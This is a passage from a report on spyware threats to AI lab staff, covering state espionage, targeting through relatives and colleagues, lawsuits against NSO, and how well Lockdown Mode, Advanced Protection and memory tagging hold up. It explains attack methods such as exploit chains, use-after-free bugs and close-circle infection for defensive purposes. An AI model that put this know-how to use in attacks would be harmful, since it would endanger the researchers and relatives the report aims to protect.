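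Company disclosures tend to be brief. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of nation-states, insiders and outside pressure on employees in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before it sold shares to the public. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that any of this has happened. But Anthropic also wrote that it had already "been targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In the quoted passage, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts there were, who was behind them or whether anyone got a job.

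Constantin also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. The labs evidently take espionage seriously, but they would hire in much the same way whether they had found spyware on employees' phones or only feared it.

The public learned about the recorder at OpenAI because it led to an arrest. Even then, the company stayed quiet for almost two weeks and coordinated the timing of the engineer's dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Someone operating zero-click spyware from another country is unlikely to appear in a San Francisco court, so the discovery of such spyware on a phone might never become public.

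The lack of public reports makes a large, careless campaign less likely. Phishing emails pass through the systems of companies such as Proofpoint, which publish what they find. Apple sends its threat notifications to phone owners, not their employers, so if hundreds of lab employees had received one in the same week, some would probably have talked about it. A few infections on carefully chosen phones would be much easier to miss.

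## Which assumptions about attacks on journalists and activists hold for lab staff?

Without a confirmed infection at a lab to learn from, people in AI mostly have to borrow security advice written for journalists and activists. Much of it is good advice for anyone with a phone. But its authors had particular victims in mind, and they made assumptions about who attacks such people, why, and what might stop the attackers. Eight of these matter here:

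| Assumption | For lab staff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants the person's contacts and plans | Holds in part | Technical knowledge may be worth more |
| The attacker is often the person's own government | Fails | Foreign states have more to gain from a lab's secrets |
| Police or border officers may seize the phone | Holds in part | The risk comes mostly with travel |
| Relatives and colleagues are a way in | Holds | Well-protected people are harder to attack directly |
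| The target has little money or technical help | Fails | Large labs have security teams |
| Exposing the attack deters it | Fails | An intelligence service has no customers to lose |
| Courts offer some remedy | Holds in part | Vendors can lose in court, but states usually have immunity |
| An infection harms mainly the victim and their sources | Fails | A leak can harm the employer and the public |

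### What the attacker wants, and whose government it is

*CatalanGate* (Scott-Railton, Campo and colleagues, 2022) identified at least 65 people targeted with Pegasus or Candiru's spyware, most of them in Catalan politics and civil society. The attacks often coincided with private strategy meetings and negotiations. Jordi Sànchez, who led a pro-independence organisation, received a Pegasus text message in April 2017, the day before the Catalan government met civil society groups to discuss a referendum. The attackers evidently wanted to know what these people would do next and with whom.

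A lab employee's calendar and contacts are also useful to an attacker, but a training method or an unpublished test result may be worth far more. The calendar then matters mainly because it shows the attacker when to listen. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on internal NSO documents made public in a US court case. According to those documents, an operator can schedule microphone recording for times when the target's calendar lists an important meeting. Operators also group targets into "cases", each of which may cover a whole organisation, so a customer could handle a lab as one case with many phones.

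The Catalan investigation doesn't conclusively identify the attacker, but strong circumstantial evidence points to the Spanish authorities. It would be typical for a government to target its own residents. An essay from the University of Toronto's Munk School lists Greece, Hungary, Poland and Spain as countries where, within a single year, state agencies faced accusations of using spyware on journalists and opposition politicians. A government that spies on its own residents can also use the local mobile carrier and the police. Sànchez went to prison after the referendum, and in 2020 he received the malicious messages while he was on weekend release.

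The assumption that the attacker is the target's own government fails for most lab staff. Their own government can ask the lab questions or legally compel it to answer. A foreign state that wants a training recipe can't do either, so it has to attack remotely or send someone.

NSO's licence terms give some lab staff a little protection. The Pegasus system checks each phone's country code and current location, and most customers are not allowed to attack American numbers. Amnesty International points out that this restriction is a policy rather than a technical limit. An engineer in San Francisco is therefore slightly safer than a colleague with a British number, but only from NSO's customers and only while NSO keeps the rule.

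Phone seizure is a realistic threat to activists because the police may arrest them for their work. Feldstein and Kot (2023) found that governments use phone forensics as well as spyware for political repression, and that some democracies are among the worst offenders. An engineer in California or London has little reason to expect the police to take their phone, but the risk is higher at a foreign border, where an officer may be able to hold the phone for an hour without arresting them. The advice for activists about phones that have been out of their hands therefore applies to lab staff when they travel abroad.

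### Reaching someone through the people around them

Relational targeting means compromising a relative, colleague or assistant to reach the person of interest. NSO calls this "close-circle infection" in a training slide and suggests it for targets who don't use a smartphone, who change phones often, whose number is unknown, or who are "highly aware and alert". A lab that trains its staff well will have many people of the last kind, which makes their families and assistants more attractive to an attacker.

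In the Catalan case, Scott-Railton and colleagues counted up to eleven targets around Carles Puigdemont, the former Catalan president. They included his wife, Marcela Topor, whose phone the attackers infected at least twice. Targeting more people raises an attacker's chance of success. If an attack on any one person has a 10% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries eleven people has about a 69% chance of infecting at least one (1 − 0.9¹¹).

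One example comes from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* describes a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council on 16 June, in a bunker 100 feet under a mountain slope in Tehran. The president, ministers and military commanders came in separate cars and carried no phones. Soon after the meeting began, Israeli jets bombed the entrances, killing a few guards but no one in the bunker. Iranian officials then discovered that Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside.

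Iran had barred many officials in sensitive jobs from using smartphones, but at first the ban didn't cover their guards. After the first day of the war, guards were supposed to carry only walkie-talkies, but someone brought a phone anyway. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, feared assassinations and had ordered large contingents of bodyguards, but this put more phones near each official. An Israeli defence official told the newspaper that this was "a weakness that we imposed on them".

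The account relies on interviews with Iranian and Israeli officials, and both groups had reasons to favor it. It makes Israel look formidable and lets Iran blame careless guards instead of spies among its leaders. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Hidden Spyware Use in War May Be More Widespread Than We Realize*, notes that the newspaper doesn't explain how Israel got into the phones. Locating a phone doesn't necessarily require an implant. The case is therefore better evidence for relational targeting than for spyware.

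The bunker example also applies imperfectly to a lab. Any phone near the bunker could reveal its location, but a guard's phone outside the door couldn't pick up the council's discussion. Someone who wants a training method needs a phone that is within earshot of the relevant conversations or receives the same documents, and a colleague's phone is the best fit. An executive assistant's phone holds the executive's calendar and much of their email, and a partner's phone may pick up one side of a video call taken at home.

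Removing every phone would still leave other equipment that can be hacked. A senior Israeli defence official cited by Michigan Public (2026) said Israel located Khamenei during the 2026 war by hacking traffic cameras in Tehran.

Of the eight assumptions, this one applies best to lab staff. Most of a lab's security measures cover only its own employees, but an attacker can target anyone close to them.

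### Staff with relatives in authoritarian states

Some governments act across borders to silence or control people who have left, a practice called transnational repression. The Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident and permanent resident of Canada, after he received a fake package notice. It attributed the attack to an operator linked to Saudi Arabia. In a later investigation with Access Now, the Citizen Lab found that attackers had targeted seven Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe.

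Relatives who stayed behind are easier to reach than the person abroad because the local government controls the police and can often get help from the mobile carrier. Researchers use the term "coercion by proxy" for threats against relatives meant to influence someone abroad.

One of the Catalan cases is close to the situation of many lab employees. The target lived in the United States and used an American SIM card, and Scott-Railton and colleagues found no sign of Pegasus on the phone. But attackers targeted both parents, who had Spanish numbers and were not politically active, on the day their child flew back to Spain. Spain is a democracy, but any government could do the same to the parents of an engineer in California.

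Spyware on a parent's phone can record what an engineer says during a weekly call. She probably says little about work, but she may mention travel dates and worries about money. Pressure through the parents is more dangerous, because an official may visit them and suggest that their daughter could be helpful, and no phone setting protects against that. Most known transnational repression aims to silence critics, so its use to obtain AI research is an inference that no public case at a frontier lab confirms, though Anthropic's filing does list outside pressure on employees as a risk.

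None of this justifies suspecting people because of their nationality. An employee whose parents receive a threat is a victim. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is exposed, since many American and British citizens have relatives in authoritarian states and many foreign nationals do not. Focusing on it would miss people with other motives, such as Peter Williams, who stole exploits from his employer for money.

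Suspicion would also discourage people from asking for help. If employees expect to lose their job or their visa sponsorship after reporting a threat, they will keep quiet, and the government making the threat will have more power over them. A lab can offer everyone the same confidential way to report pressure. Temporarily suspending the person's access to model weights may sometimes make sense, because nobody can force them to hand over what they can't reach. But the lab should do this only in response to a specific threat, and the employee should have a say in the decision.

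### Money, help and publicity

Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) calls the work of groups that defend people against spyware "consistently under-resourced". Advice for activists therefore favours free measures that one person can manage. Staff at a large lab can expect much more help, such as a managed laptop and colleagues who investigate a suspicious login at night. That help may cover only the employer's equipment. Most of the compromised executive phones that ANSSI handled were personal devices, and a lab's security team is even less involved with a spouse's phone.

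Civil society groups also publish attacks in the hope of stopping them. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists exposure as a possible response to illicit spyware use. Exposure works best against people with something to lose. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, NSO told the judge before the court barred it from WhatsApp that such an order could "force NSO out of business". In 2026 a Greek court convicted spyware executives in what Meta describes as the first criminal conviction of its kind. The case relied on forensic evidence and investigative reporting by civil society. Rozen reports that in February Polish prosecutors charged two former intelligence chiefs over the use of Pegasus.

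Efforts to deter spyware use still have a weak record. Common Dreams reported in December 2025 that customers in several countries were still using Predator despite US sanctions on its maker. Amnesty International USA (2026) complained that nobody had carried out the recommendations Stelios Kouloglou's European Parliament committee made three years earlier.

A foreign intelligence service that builds its own tools has even less to fear. Prosecutors at home won't charge its officers for doing their job, and it has no investors to worry about. If exposed, it may lose an exploit, which is expensive but replaceable. Sharing the technical details of an attack probably won't make the attacker give up, but a lab that finds spyware still has a good reason to do it, because the phone's maker can then fix the flaw and warn other targets.

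### What WhatsApp won from NSO

The strongest evidence that courts can help is WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, which began in October 2019. That May, NSO had used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to attack about 1,400 devices. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, traces the main steps:

- In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.
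- In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.
- In October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, about $4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users.
- In June 2026, WhatsApp asked her to hold NSO in contempt for breaking that order.
- On 16 October 2026, she refused.

The final judgment was for $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is about $3,200 per device, and the total is less than Crowdfense offers for a single iPhone zero-click chain. The injunction is the greater threat to NSO. It bars the company from developing or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from creating accounts there, and it orders NSO to delete code that depends on the service. Hamilton declined to suspend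 the injunction during NSO's appeal. The appeal also challenges the findings on liability and damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by late October 2026.

WhatsApp's contempt motion relied on a declaration by one Meta investigator. He attributed 23 new accounts to NSO because they matched patterns that Meta associates with NSO's testing, but he didn't disclose the details. Judge Hamilton found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her view that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

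Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". The judge's position is also understandable, because a court shouldn't punish a company over a claim it can't check. A lab would have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because it might have to explain both its monitoring and the stolen method to prove what an intruder took. A judge can keep evidence from the public, but the other side's lawyers would normally see it.

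### Could a lab or an employee sue a foreign state?

Lab staff could sue a foreign government for spying on them, but in the United States the suit would probably fail. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives foreign states immunity in American courts unless an exception applies. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim by an Ethiopian-born American who alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with FinFisher's spyware. The court held that the exception for injuries in the United States didn't apply because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad, as it does in nearly every remote spyware attack.

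English courts have been more receptive. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed the Saudi satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir to sue Saudi Arabia over Pegasus because he claimed personal injury. An employee who suffered psychological harm might use the same argument, but it wouldn't obviously help a company whose training recipe was stolen.

The vendor, if there is one, is an easier defendant, but few individuals could afford to fight one in court for years. Salvadoran journalists who sued NSO in the United States had to appeal after a judge dismissed their case. NSO argued that an American court was an inconvenient place to hear such claims, according to EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits Spyware Loses*. In the WhatsApp case, NSO refused to hand over evidence after the court ordered it to, according to EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*, and the judge sanctioned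 it.

A company has a stronger legal claim if the attack went through its own systems. WhatsApp could show that NSO's installation server sent messages through its Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. A lab would have no such record of an iMessage attack on an employee's personal phone. It might have a record if the intruder then used a stolen session token to enter the lab's servers, but it would still need to identify a defendant who lacks immunity.

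### Who bears the harm

Advisers to civil society usually let the victim decide whether to hand over a phone for examination or publish the result. That is fair when the victim has the most to lose, although El Faro's loss of sources shows that an attack affects other people even then. If a lab employee's phone held a working jailbreak or a list of unpatched flaws, most of the harm would fall on strangers. An employee who ignored a spyware warning from Apple would be putting them at risk, so a lab has good grounds to require staff to report such warnings.

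### Four people

All four of the people below are exposed through relatives and colleagues, risk seizure mainly when they travel, and would struggle to sue a foreign state. The other five assumptions separate them:

| Assumption | Engineer with access to weights | Alignment researcher at a lab | Evaluator at a small nonprofit | Academic who advises a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker wants contacts and plans | In part | In part | In part | Holds |
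| Attacker is their own government | Fails | Fails | Fails | In part |
| Little money or technical help | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Exposure deters the attacker | Fails | Fails | In part | In part |
| Harm falls mainly on victim and sources | Fails | Fails | Fails | In part |

Among lab staff, engineers are the least like activists as targets. An intruder would want an engineer's credentials more than their conversations, and the lab can limit what those credentials give access to. Advice about securing phones still helps, but most of the protection has to come from the employer.

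The alignment researcher, who studies how to make models behave as intended, has the same employer and much the same help, but often discusses their work with people at universities and nonprofits. An attacker may therefore reach them through a contact the lab's security team has never heard of.

The **evaluator** has access to a model before its release and may know its dangerous abilities as well as anyone at the lab. A nonprofit with a dozen employees may have nobody who works on security full time, and the evaluator may use a personal phone for everything. The evaluator could be the easiest of the four targets for a state that wants to know what an unreleased model can do. Customers of mercenary spyware vendors are also plausible attackers, and they have more to fear from exposure than a major intelligence service does. The evaluator needs free, simple measures as much as an activist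 does, but a leak from the evaluator could do as much damage as one from the lab.

The **academic** most closely resembles a civil society target. An attacker would want to know what advice the government is getting and from whom, as TA419 probably did. The academic's own government may also be interested, particularly if the academic advises one ministry and criticises another. The university may protect its email accounts but is unlikely to examine a professor's personal phone. If the academic criticises the government of a country where their parents live, the advice written for exiled journalists applies almost unchanged.

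## How much do the hardened modes of phones protect?

An evaluator at a small nonprofit, or an academic with a personal phone, has to rely mostly on the phone's built-in protections. The strongest free one is a hardened mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. Apple offers Lockdown Mode, Google offers Advanced Protection for Android, and WhatsApp offers strict account settings. Staff at large labs can use the same settings, although the public evidence that these settings work comes from other people's phones.

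### Why fewer features mean fewer ways in

A phone's attack surface is all the software that an outsider can reach with data they choose. An incoming picture reaches the code that decodes its format, and phones support many formats, including old ones that hardly anyone sends. FORCEDENTRY exploited the decoder for JBIG2, a format for scanned pages, which was on every iPhone even though few owners had heard of the format.

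A hardened mode can help against zero-days by blocking whole types of file. This protects the phone from every flaw in the code that handles those files, including flaws that only an attacker knows about, whereas a software update fixes flaws that its developer already knows about. The drawback is that the phone also blocks harmless files of those types.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022. The middle column below follows Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, and the last column gives the stage of an attack that each restriction affects:

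| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Blocks most attachments except certain images, videos and audio; turns off links and link previews | Zero-click entry through the code for the blocked files; an easy way to deliver a one-click link |
| Web pages | Turns off some complex web technologies | Many ways to run code in the browser |
| FaceTime | Blocks calls unless the user has called that person in the past 30 days | Zero-click entry through a stranger's call |
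| Apple services | Blocks invitations unless the user has invited that person before | Entry through less familiar features, such as the Home app |
| Wired connections | Requires the owner to unlock the phone first | Data extraction from a seized, locked phone |
| Networks | Doesn't join unsecured Wi-Fi automatically; turns off 2G | Some ways to intercept traffic, including fake phone masts that push phones onto 2G |
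| Configuration profiles | Refuses new ones | Lasting control of the phone's settings through a malicious profile |

The web technologies that Lockdown Mode blocks include just-in-time (JIT) compilation, according to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*. JIT compilation translates a web page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is open, so that it runs faster. The compiler is complicated and has often had exploitable flaws. It also needs memory in which the browser can write new machine code and then run it, which is very useful to an attacker. Without JIT compilation, some pages are slower, and the attacker has to find a different flaw and a harder way to exploit it.

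Most of Lockdown Mode's restrictions affect the first stage of an exploit chain, closing most of the entry points. The mode does much less to prevent the sandbox escape and the step to full privileges, so an attacker who still compromises an app can carry on from there.

Attackers have some ways in. The phone still decodes the image types it accepts. The attachment rules apply to Apple's Messages app, but WhatsApp and Signal process files with their own code. Users can also exempt websites from the browser restrictions. Apple advises exempting only trusted sites, but watering hole attacks come from sites their targets trust. The mode has to be turned on separately on each device, so someone who turns it on only on their phone leaves their Mac unhardened.

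### How Android and WhatsApp compare

Google's Advanced Protection came to phones with Android 16 in 2025. Like Lockdown Mode, it turns off 2G, and it disables the optimisers in Chrome that perform JIT compilation. It also limits USB connections while the phone is locked and restarts the phone after it has stayed locked for three days. These last two measures hinder someone who has seized the phone.

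Advanced Protection also stops the owner from installing apps from outside approved stores. This matters more on Android than on iPhones, which have always restricted such apps. It should stop much of the cheap spyware that phishing pages present as a useful app, which is apparently how the Italian UltraMob spyware reached Android users. But it does little about attachments in messaging apps, so a zero-click message sent through WhatsApp still reaches much the same code.

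WhatsApp's strict account settings, introduced in January 2026, close part of that gap. They block attachments from people outside the user's contacts, silence calls from unknown numbers, turn off link previews and limit who can add the user to a group. Paragon's customers delivered Graphite by adding a target to a group and sending a PDF, so these settings would have hindered both steps.

Restrictions on unknown contacts would not stop an attacker who had first taken over a colleague's account, because the phone would treat the attacker as a contact. Silencing a WhatsApp call protects against a zero-click attack only if WhatsApp also keeps the call's data from reaching the phone.

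### How memory tagging catches an error

Known mercenary spyware chains against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers all exploit memory errors, according to Apple's 2025 post *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. The post introduced a defence of the same name, which is built into Apple's newer chips and always on.

A common memory error is the use-after-free. A program stores something in a block of memory and keeps a pointer, which records where the block is. It later releases the block but goes on using the pointer. If an attacker can get their own data into the block in the meantime, the program may treat that data as its own. Memory tagging gives every block a secret tag and puts the same tag on the pointer. The hardware compares the two at each access:

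| Step | Tag on the block | Tag on the pointer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The messaging app stores a sender's photo and reads it | 7 | 7 | The tags match, and the app gets the photo |
| 2. The app releases the block but keeps the old pointer | 7 | 7 | Nothing yet |
| 3. The system reuses the block for text from the attacker and changes its tag | 12 | 12 (new pointer) | The tags match, and the phone stores the text |
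| 4. The app follows the old pointer | 12 | 7 | The tags differ, so the hardware blocks the access and the system can shut down the app |

Without tags, the app would read the attacker's text in step 4 as if it were the photo. The iMessage flaw that iVerify called NICKNAME was this kind of error. Tagging can turn a possible break-in into a crash, but it doesn't remove the bug.

The same check catches a program that writes past the end of its block of memory, because Apple's system gives neighbouring blocks different tags. FORCEDENTRY began with this kind of error.

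There are only 16 possible tags, so a random guess succeeds about once in 16 attempts. An attack that needs two correct guesses succeeds about once in 256, and each wrong guess may crash the app and leave a log for an investigator. Attackers would therefore rather learn the tags than guess them. Researchers have done this on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny differences in timing. Apple says it designed its chips to prevent this.

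Apple includes the memory-tagging defence in its A19, M5 and later chips, which are used in the iPhone 17 models, the iPhone Air, newer iPhones and the latest Macs. It covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other Apple processes. Developers of other apps have to adopt tagging themselves. On Android, Google offers tagging to people who opt in to its programme for at-risk users. GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for Pixel phones, had its own version before Apple did, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025).

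Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild real exploit chains to work against the new defence, and failed even when it swapped in new flaws. Apple published the results for six of the chains. These results are encouraging, though Apple both chose the chains and judged the results.

Memory tagging also can't catch an overflow that stays inside one block of memory, because the whole block has the same tag. It doesn't help against attacks that use no memory error, such as FORCEDENTRY's escape from the sandbox.

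In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the Mac's core software that worked despite the new defence. Its small team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, although Apple had spent five years trying to make such exploits impractical. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif thought the model would have struggled to get past the defence without human experts. The exploit had to start from an ordinary user account on the Mac, so it was only the last part of an attack.

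### Has anyone broken into a phone in Lockdown Mode?

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's Security Lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. The Citizen Lab has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked an attack, and MacRumors reports that one involved Pegasus and the other Predator.

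The Coruna exploit kit stopped running if it detected that the phone was in Lockdown Mode or, as SecurityWeek reported, that the browser was in private mode. This protected some people with old software from a kit that had affected at least 42,000 devices, by iVerify's count in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). The developers apparently wanted to avoid leaving traces on the phones of careful people. But the check doesn't prove that their exploits would have failed in these modes, and another user of the kit could delete it.

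Lockdown Mode may also help when the authorities seize a phone. In January 2026 the FBI raided the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, during an investigation into leaks of classified information. According to the court record quoted in Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (2026), the FBI's forensic unit "could not extract that device" because it was in Lockdown Mode. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone* adds the caveat "at least for now". The record covers only the FBI's attempts up to that point, and the agency could still try other techniques.

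In the autumn of 2026, the company Calif showed that people with enough skill can break into a phone in Lockdown Mode. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) describes its earlier demonstrations. In October, Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro, removing Apple's restrictions and gaining full control of the phone. The attack bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement, and the jailbreak survived a restart. A week later, Calif did the same to Apple's new iPhone Duo through Signal and iMessage. Apple fixed most of the flaws in iOS 27.2 on 26 October.

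On 3 November Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro being jailbroken in Lockdown Mode. The phone's user accepted a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files to nearby devices, and the PDF triggered the jailbreak. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* explains that the phone had downloaded iOS 27.2 but not yet installed it when the PDF arrived, so the video does not support the claim in Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* that even updating to iOS 27.2 did not help. It is still unclear whether the attack works on a phone already running iOS 27.2, as Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) points out.

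The attacker had to be near the phone, and its owner had to accept the file, so this wasn't a zero-click attack. These requirements make the attack harder, but less so at an AI conference, where it's normal for a stranger to offer someone a PDF of a paper.

Calif doesn't sell spyware and reports its findings to Apple, so Apple's statement of March 2026 may well still be true. But the statement covers only mercenary spyware, not the tools that states build for themselves, and only the attacks Apple knows about.

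Apple hasn't published how many targets had Lockdown Mode on, so it's unclear how much the lack of confirmed infections in that mode proves. Suppose investigators have confirmed 200 iPhone infections since 2022 and the mode did nothing at all. If one target in 50 had it on, the chance that none of the 200 infected phones was in the mode would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so finding none would be strong evidence that the mode helps. If only one in 500 had it on, the chance would be about 67%, and finding none would prove very little. Because the real share is unknown, the two confirmed blocks are better evidence than the absence of infections.

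### Updates, restarts, ad blocking and separate phones

Updates are free, but they protect recent phones best. On 28 September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics software that attackers may have used against specific people on versions before iOS 27. The iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which can't run iOS 26 or 27, got the fix four weeks later.

Moving to each new major version promptly also helps. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* describes a different flaw that attackers may have used on versions before iOS 26. Apple gives no dates for the attacks, so iOS 26 may not have been available to the victims. But someone who stays on last year's software may wait longer for a fix to a flaw that attackers already know how to exploit.

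**Restarts** remove many implants from the phone's memory, though some intrusions can survive them, as Calif's jailbreak shows. Restarting before crossing a border also makes the phone's files much harder to extract, because most of them stay encrypted until the owner enters the passcode.

**Ad blocking** closes the route that Discover-Tech's customers used. The Citizen Lab recommends that governments require it on their devices and networks and switch off advertising IDs on government phones. According to iTnews, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, already requires organisations that follow its Essential Eight framework to block internet ads in browsers, even at the framework's lowest level. In its newer framework, the agency asks them to consider the connections that every app makes.

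That broader approach is the right one because so much of Discover-Tech's bidding was for space in mobile apps. A filter that blocks lookups of advertising servers' addresses can cover the whole phone, although some ads will get through. Switching off the advertising ID makes it harder to recognise one phone across different apps, but it doesn't hide the phone's IP address, so an employee on the office network would still be identifiable as someone at the lab.

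**Removing apps** reduces the attack surface. Messaging apps are the best ones to remove, since they accept data from strangers, followed by free apps that show ads. A researcher who has three messaging apps but uses only one can delete the other two without missing much.

Using a separate phone for messages from strangers keeps a successful exploit away from the documents and accounts on the main phone. *Experience Report on the Challenges and Opportunities in Securing Smartphones* (Shafqat, Topcuoglu and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder who gets in through one chat app may still reach the other chats on the same phone. The spare phone should stay out of meetings, because an intruder could listen through its microphone.

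Shafqat and colleagues tried to give more protection to journalists who had asked them for help. They ran each chat app on its own virtual phone on a remote server, and the user operated it through screen sharing. A malicious message would reach only the virtual phone, which the system regularly reset to a clean copy. But they had trouble keeping the virtual phones running reliably and affordably, and network delays made them less pleasant to use. They presented the project as lessons learned rather than a finished product. Using a second phone is cruder, but anyone can set one up in an afternoon.

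### Why people leave the modes off

Ordinary calls, text messages and emergency calls still work in Lockdown Mode, so BGR exaggerates when it claims that the mode makes a phone "almost completely unusable". The annoyances are smaller and depend on the person. Shared photo albums disappear from the phone, and some websites lose their fonts or images. iDrop News' *The iPhone's Lockdown Mode Is Still a Hacker's Worst Nightmare* adds that incoming calls don't ring on an Apple Watch, and that some VPN apps, which encrypt the phone's internet traffic, rely on configuration profiles that can't be installed while the mode is on. Users need to install those profiles before they turn it on. Any enrollment in an employer's management system also has to happen first.

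Shafqat and colleagues called the mode "overly prohibitive" because it blocks so many attachments. They also noted that a website's operator can detect that a phone isn't loading the site's fonts and infer that the visitor may be an important target. This matters most for someone who is the only person nearby using the mode. If a whole lab uses it, the missing fonts reveal little more than the lab's IP address already does.

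There is little evidence on why high-risk people don't use these modes. Shafqat and colleagues tested how usable people found the remote phones and didn't survey users of Lockdown Mode. But the journalists they spoke to needed WhatsApp because their sources already used it, which suggests one reason security advice fails. AI researchers have the same problem with whatever app their collaborators prefer.

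Apple's own description probably puts people off too. It calls Lockdown Mode an "extreme" protection for "very few individuals" and adds that most people will never face such an attack. An alignment researcher could easily conclude that the mode is meant for dissidents. Many people may consider it only after they receive a warning. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert*, from August 2026, relays the advice that anyone notified should turn it on. The advice is good, but by then an intruder may already have copied the training recipe. Someone who knows valuable secrets would do better to try the mode for two weeks before any warning and see which features they miss.

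### How much is left against OC4 and OC5?

The ratings below, for leading state hacking groups (OC4) and the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), are judgements based on how each measure works. Nobody has published a test of them against either kind of attacker:

| Measure | Against OC4 | Against OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates on a recent phone | Essential, because they remove the cheap options | Essential but far from enough |
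| Lockdown Mode | Strong | Moderate |
| Android's Advanced Protection | Moderate; strong against fake apps | Weak to moderate |
| WhatsApp's strict settings | Moderate; weak if a contact's account is compromised | Weak |
| Memory tagging | Strong | Moderate |
| Regular restarts | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Ad blocking and no advertising ID | Strong against that one route | Moderate against that one route |
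| Separate phone for strangers | Moderate | Weak to moderate |

Lockdown Mode and memory tagging help most against an OC4 operation because they make attacks harder for it to afford. An iPhone zero-click chain already takes at least half of its budget, and one that also beats Lockdown Mode on a new iPhone would presumably cost more and stop working sooner. An attacker might still buy one for a phone that holds a training method worth hundreds of millions, but would have to weigh the expense. An OC5 attacker can pay for several such chains, so the protections help mainly by raising its risk of exposure each time it uses one.

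The benefit also depends on how many people on a team use the mode, because a training recipe is usually on more than one phone. In the example of Puigdemont's circle, an attacker with eleven targets and a 10% chance against each has a 69% chance of infecting at least one phone. Suppose the eleven are a research team and Lockdown Mode lowers the chance for each phone to 2%. If five of them turn it on, the attacker's overall chance falls only to 52%, but if all eleven do, it falls to 20%. These figures are invented, but the last few people to turn the mode on would add the most protection with any similar figures. A lab would therefore gain more from getting a whole team to use Lockdown Mode than from persuading a few enthusiasts to add a second phone and a daily restart.

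An attacker who finds all eleven phones hardened may go after the team's passwords instead. A phone's hardened mode can't stop someone from typing a password into a convincing fake login page on a laptop.

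## How are accounts taken over without spyware, and what prevents it?

An attacker who can't get into a phone can often read the same messages by logging in to the owner's account. This requires no exploit chain, works from any country and may leave no evidence on the phone. Many phones also back up to the cloud, and an attacker who controls the account may be able to download the backup. According to 9to5Mac, such access would have exposed practically everything on the phones of iPhone users targeted in a recent Middle Eastern phishing campaign.

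In Access Now's *Espionage for repression*, the organization's Marwa Fatafta calls targeted phishing "often a cheaper alternative or a complementary tool to spyware". The Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy has faced both. The Citizen Lab found that attackers had targeted his phone with Predator spyware between May and September 2023, and it blamed the Egyptian authorities. Within weeks, someone tried to phish his online accounts.

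### A fake login page that checks the password

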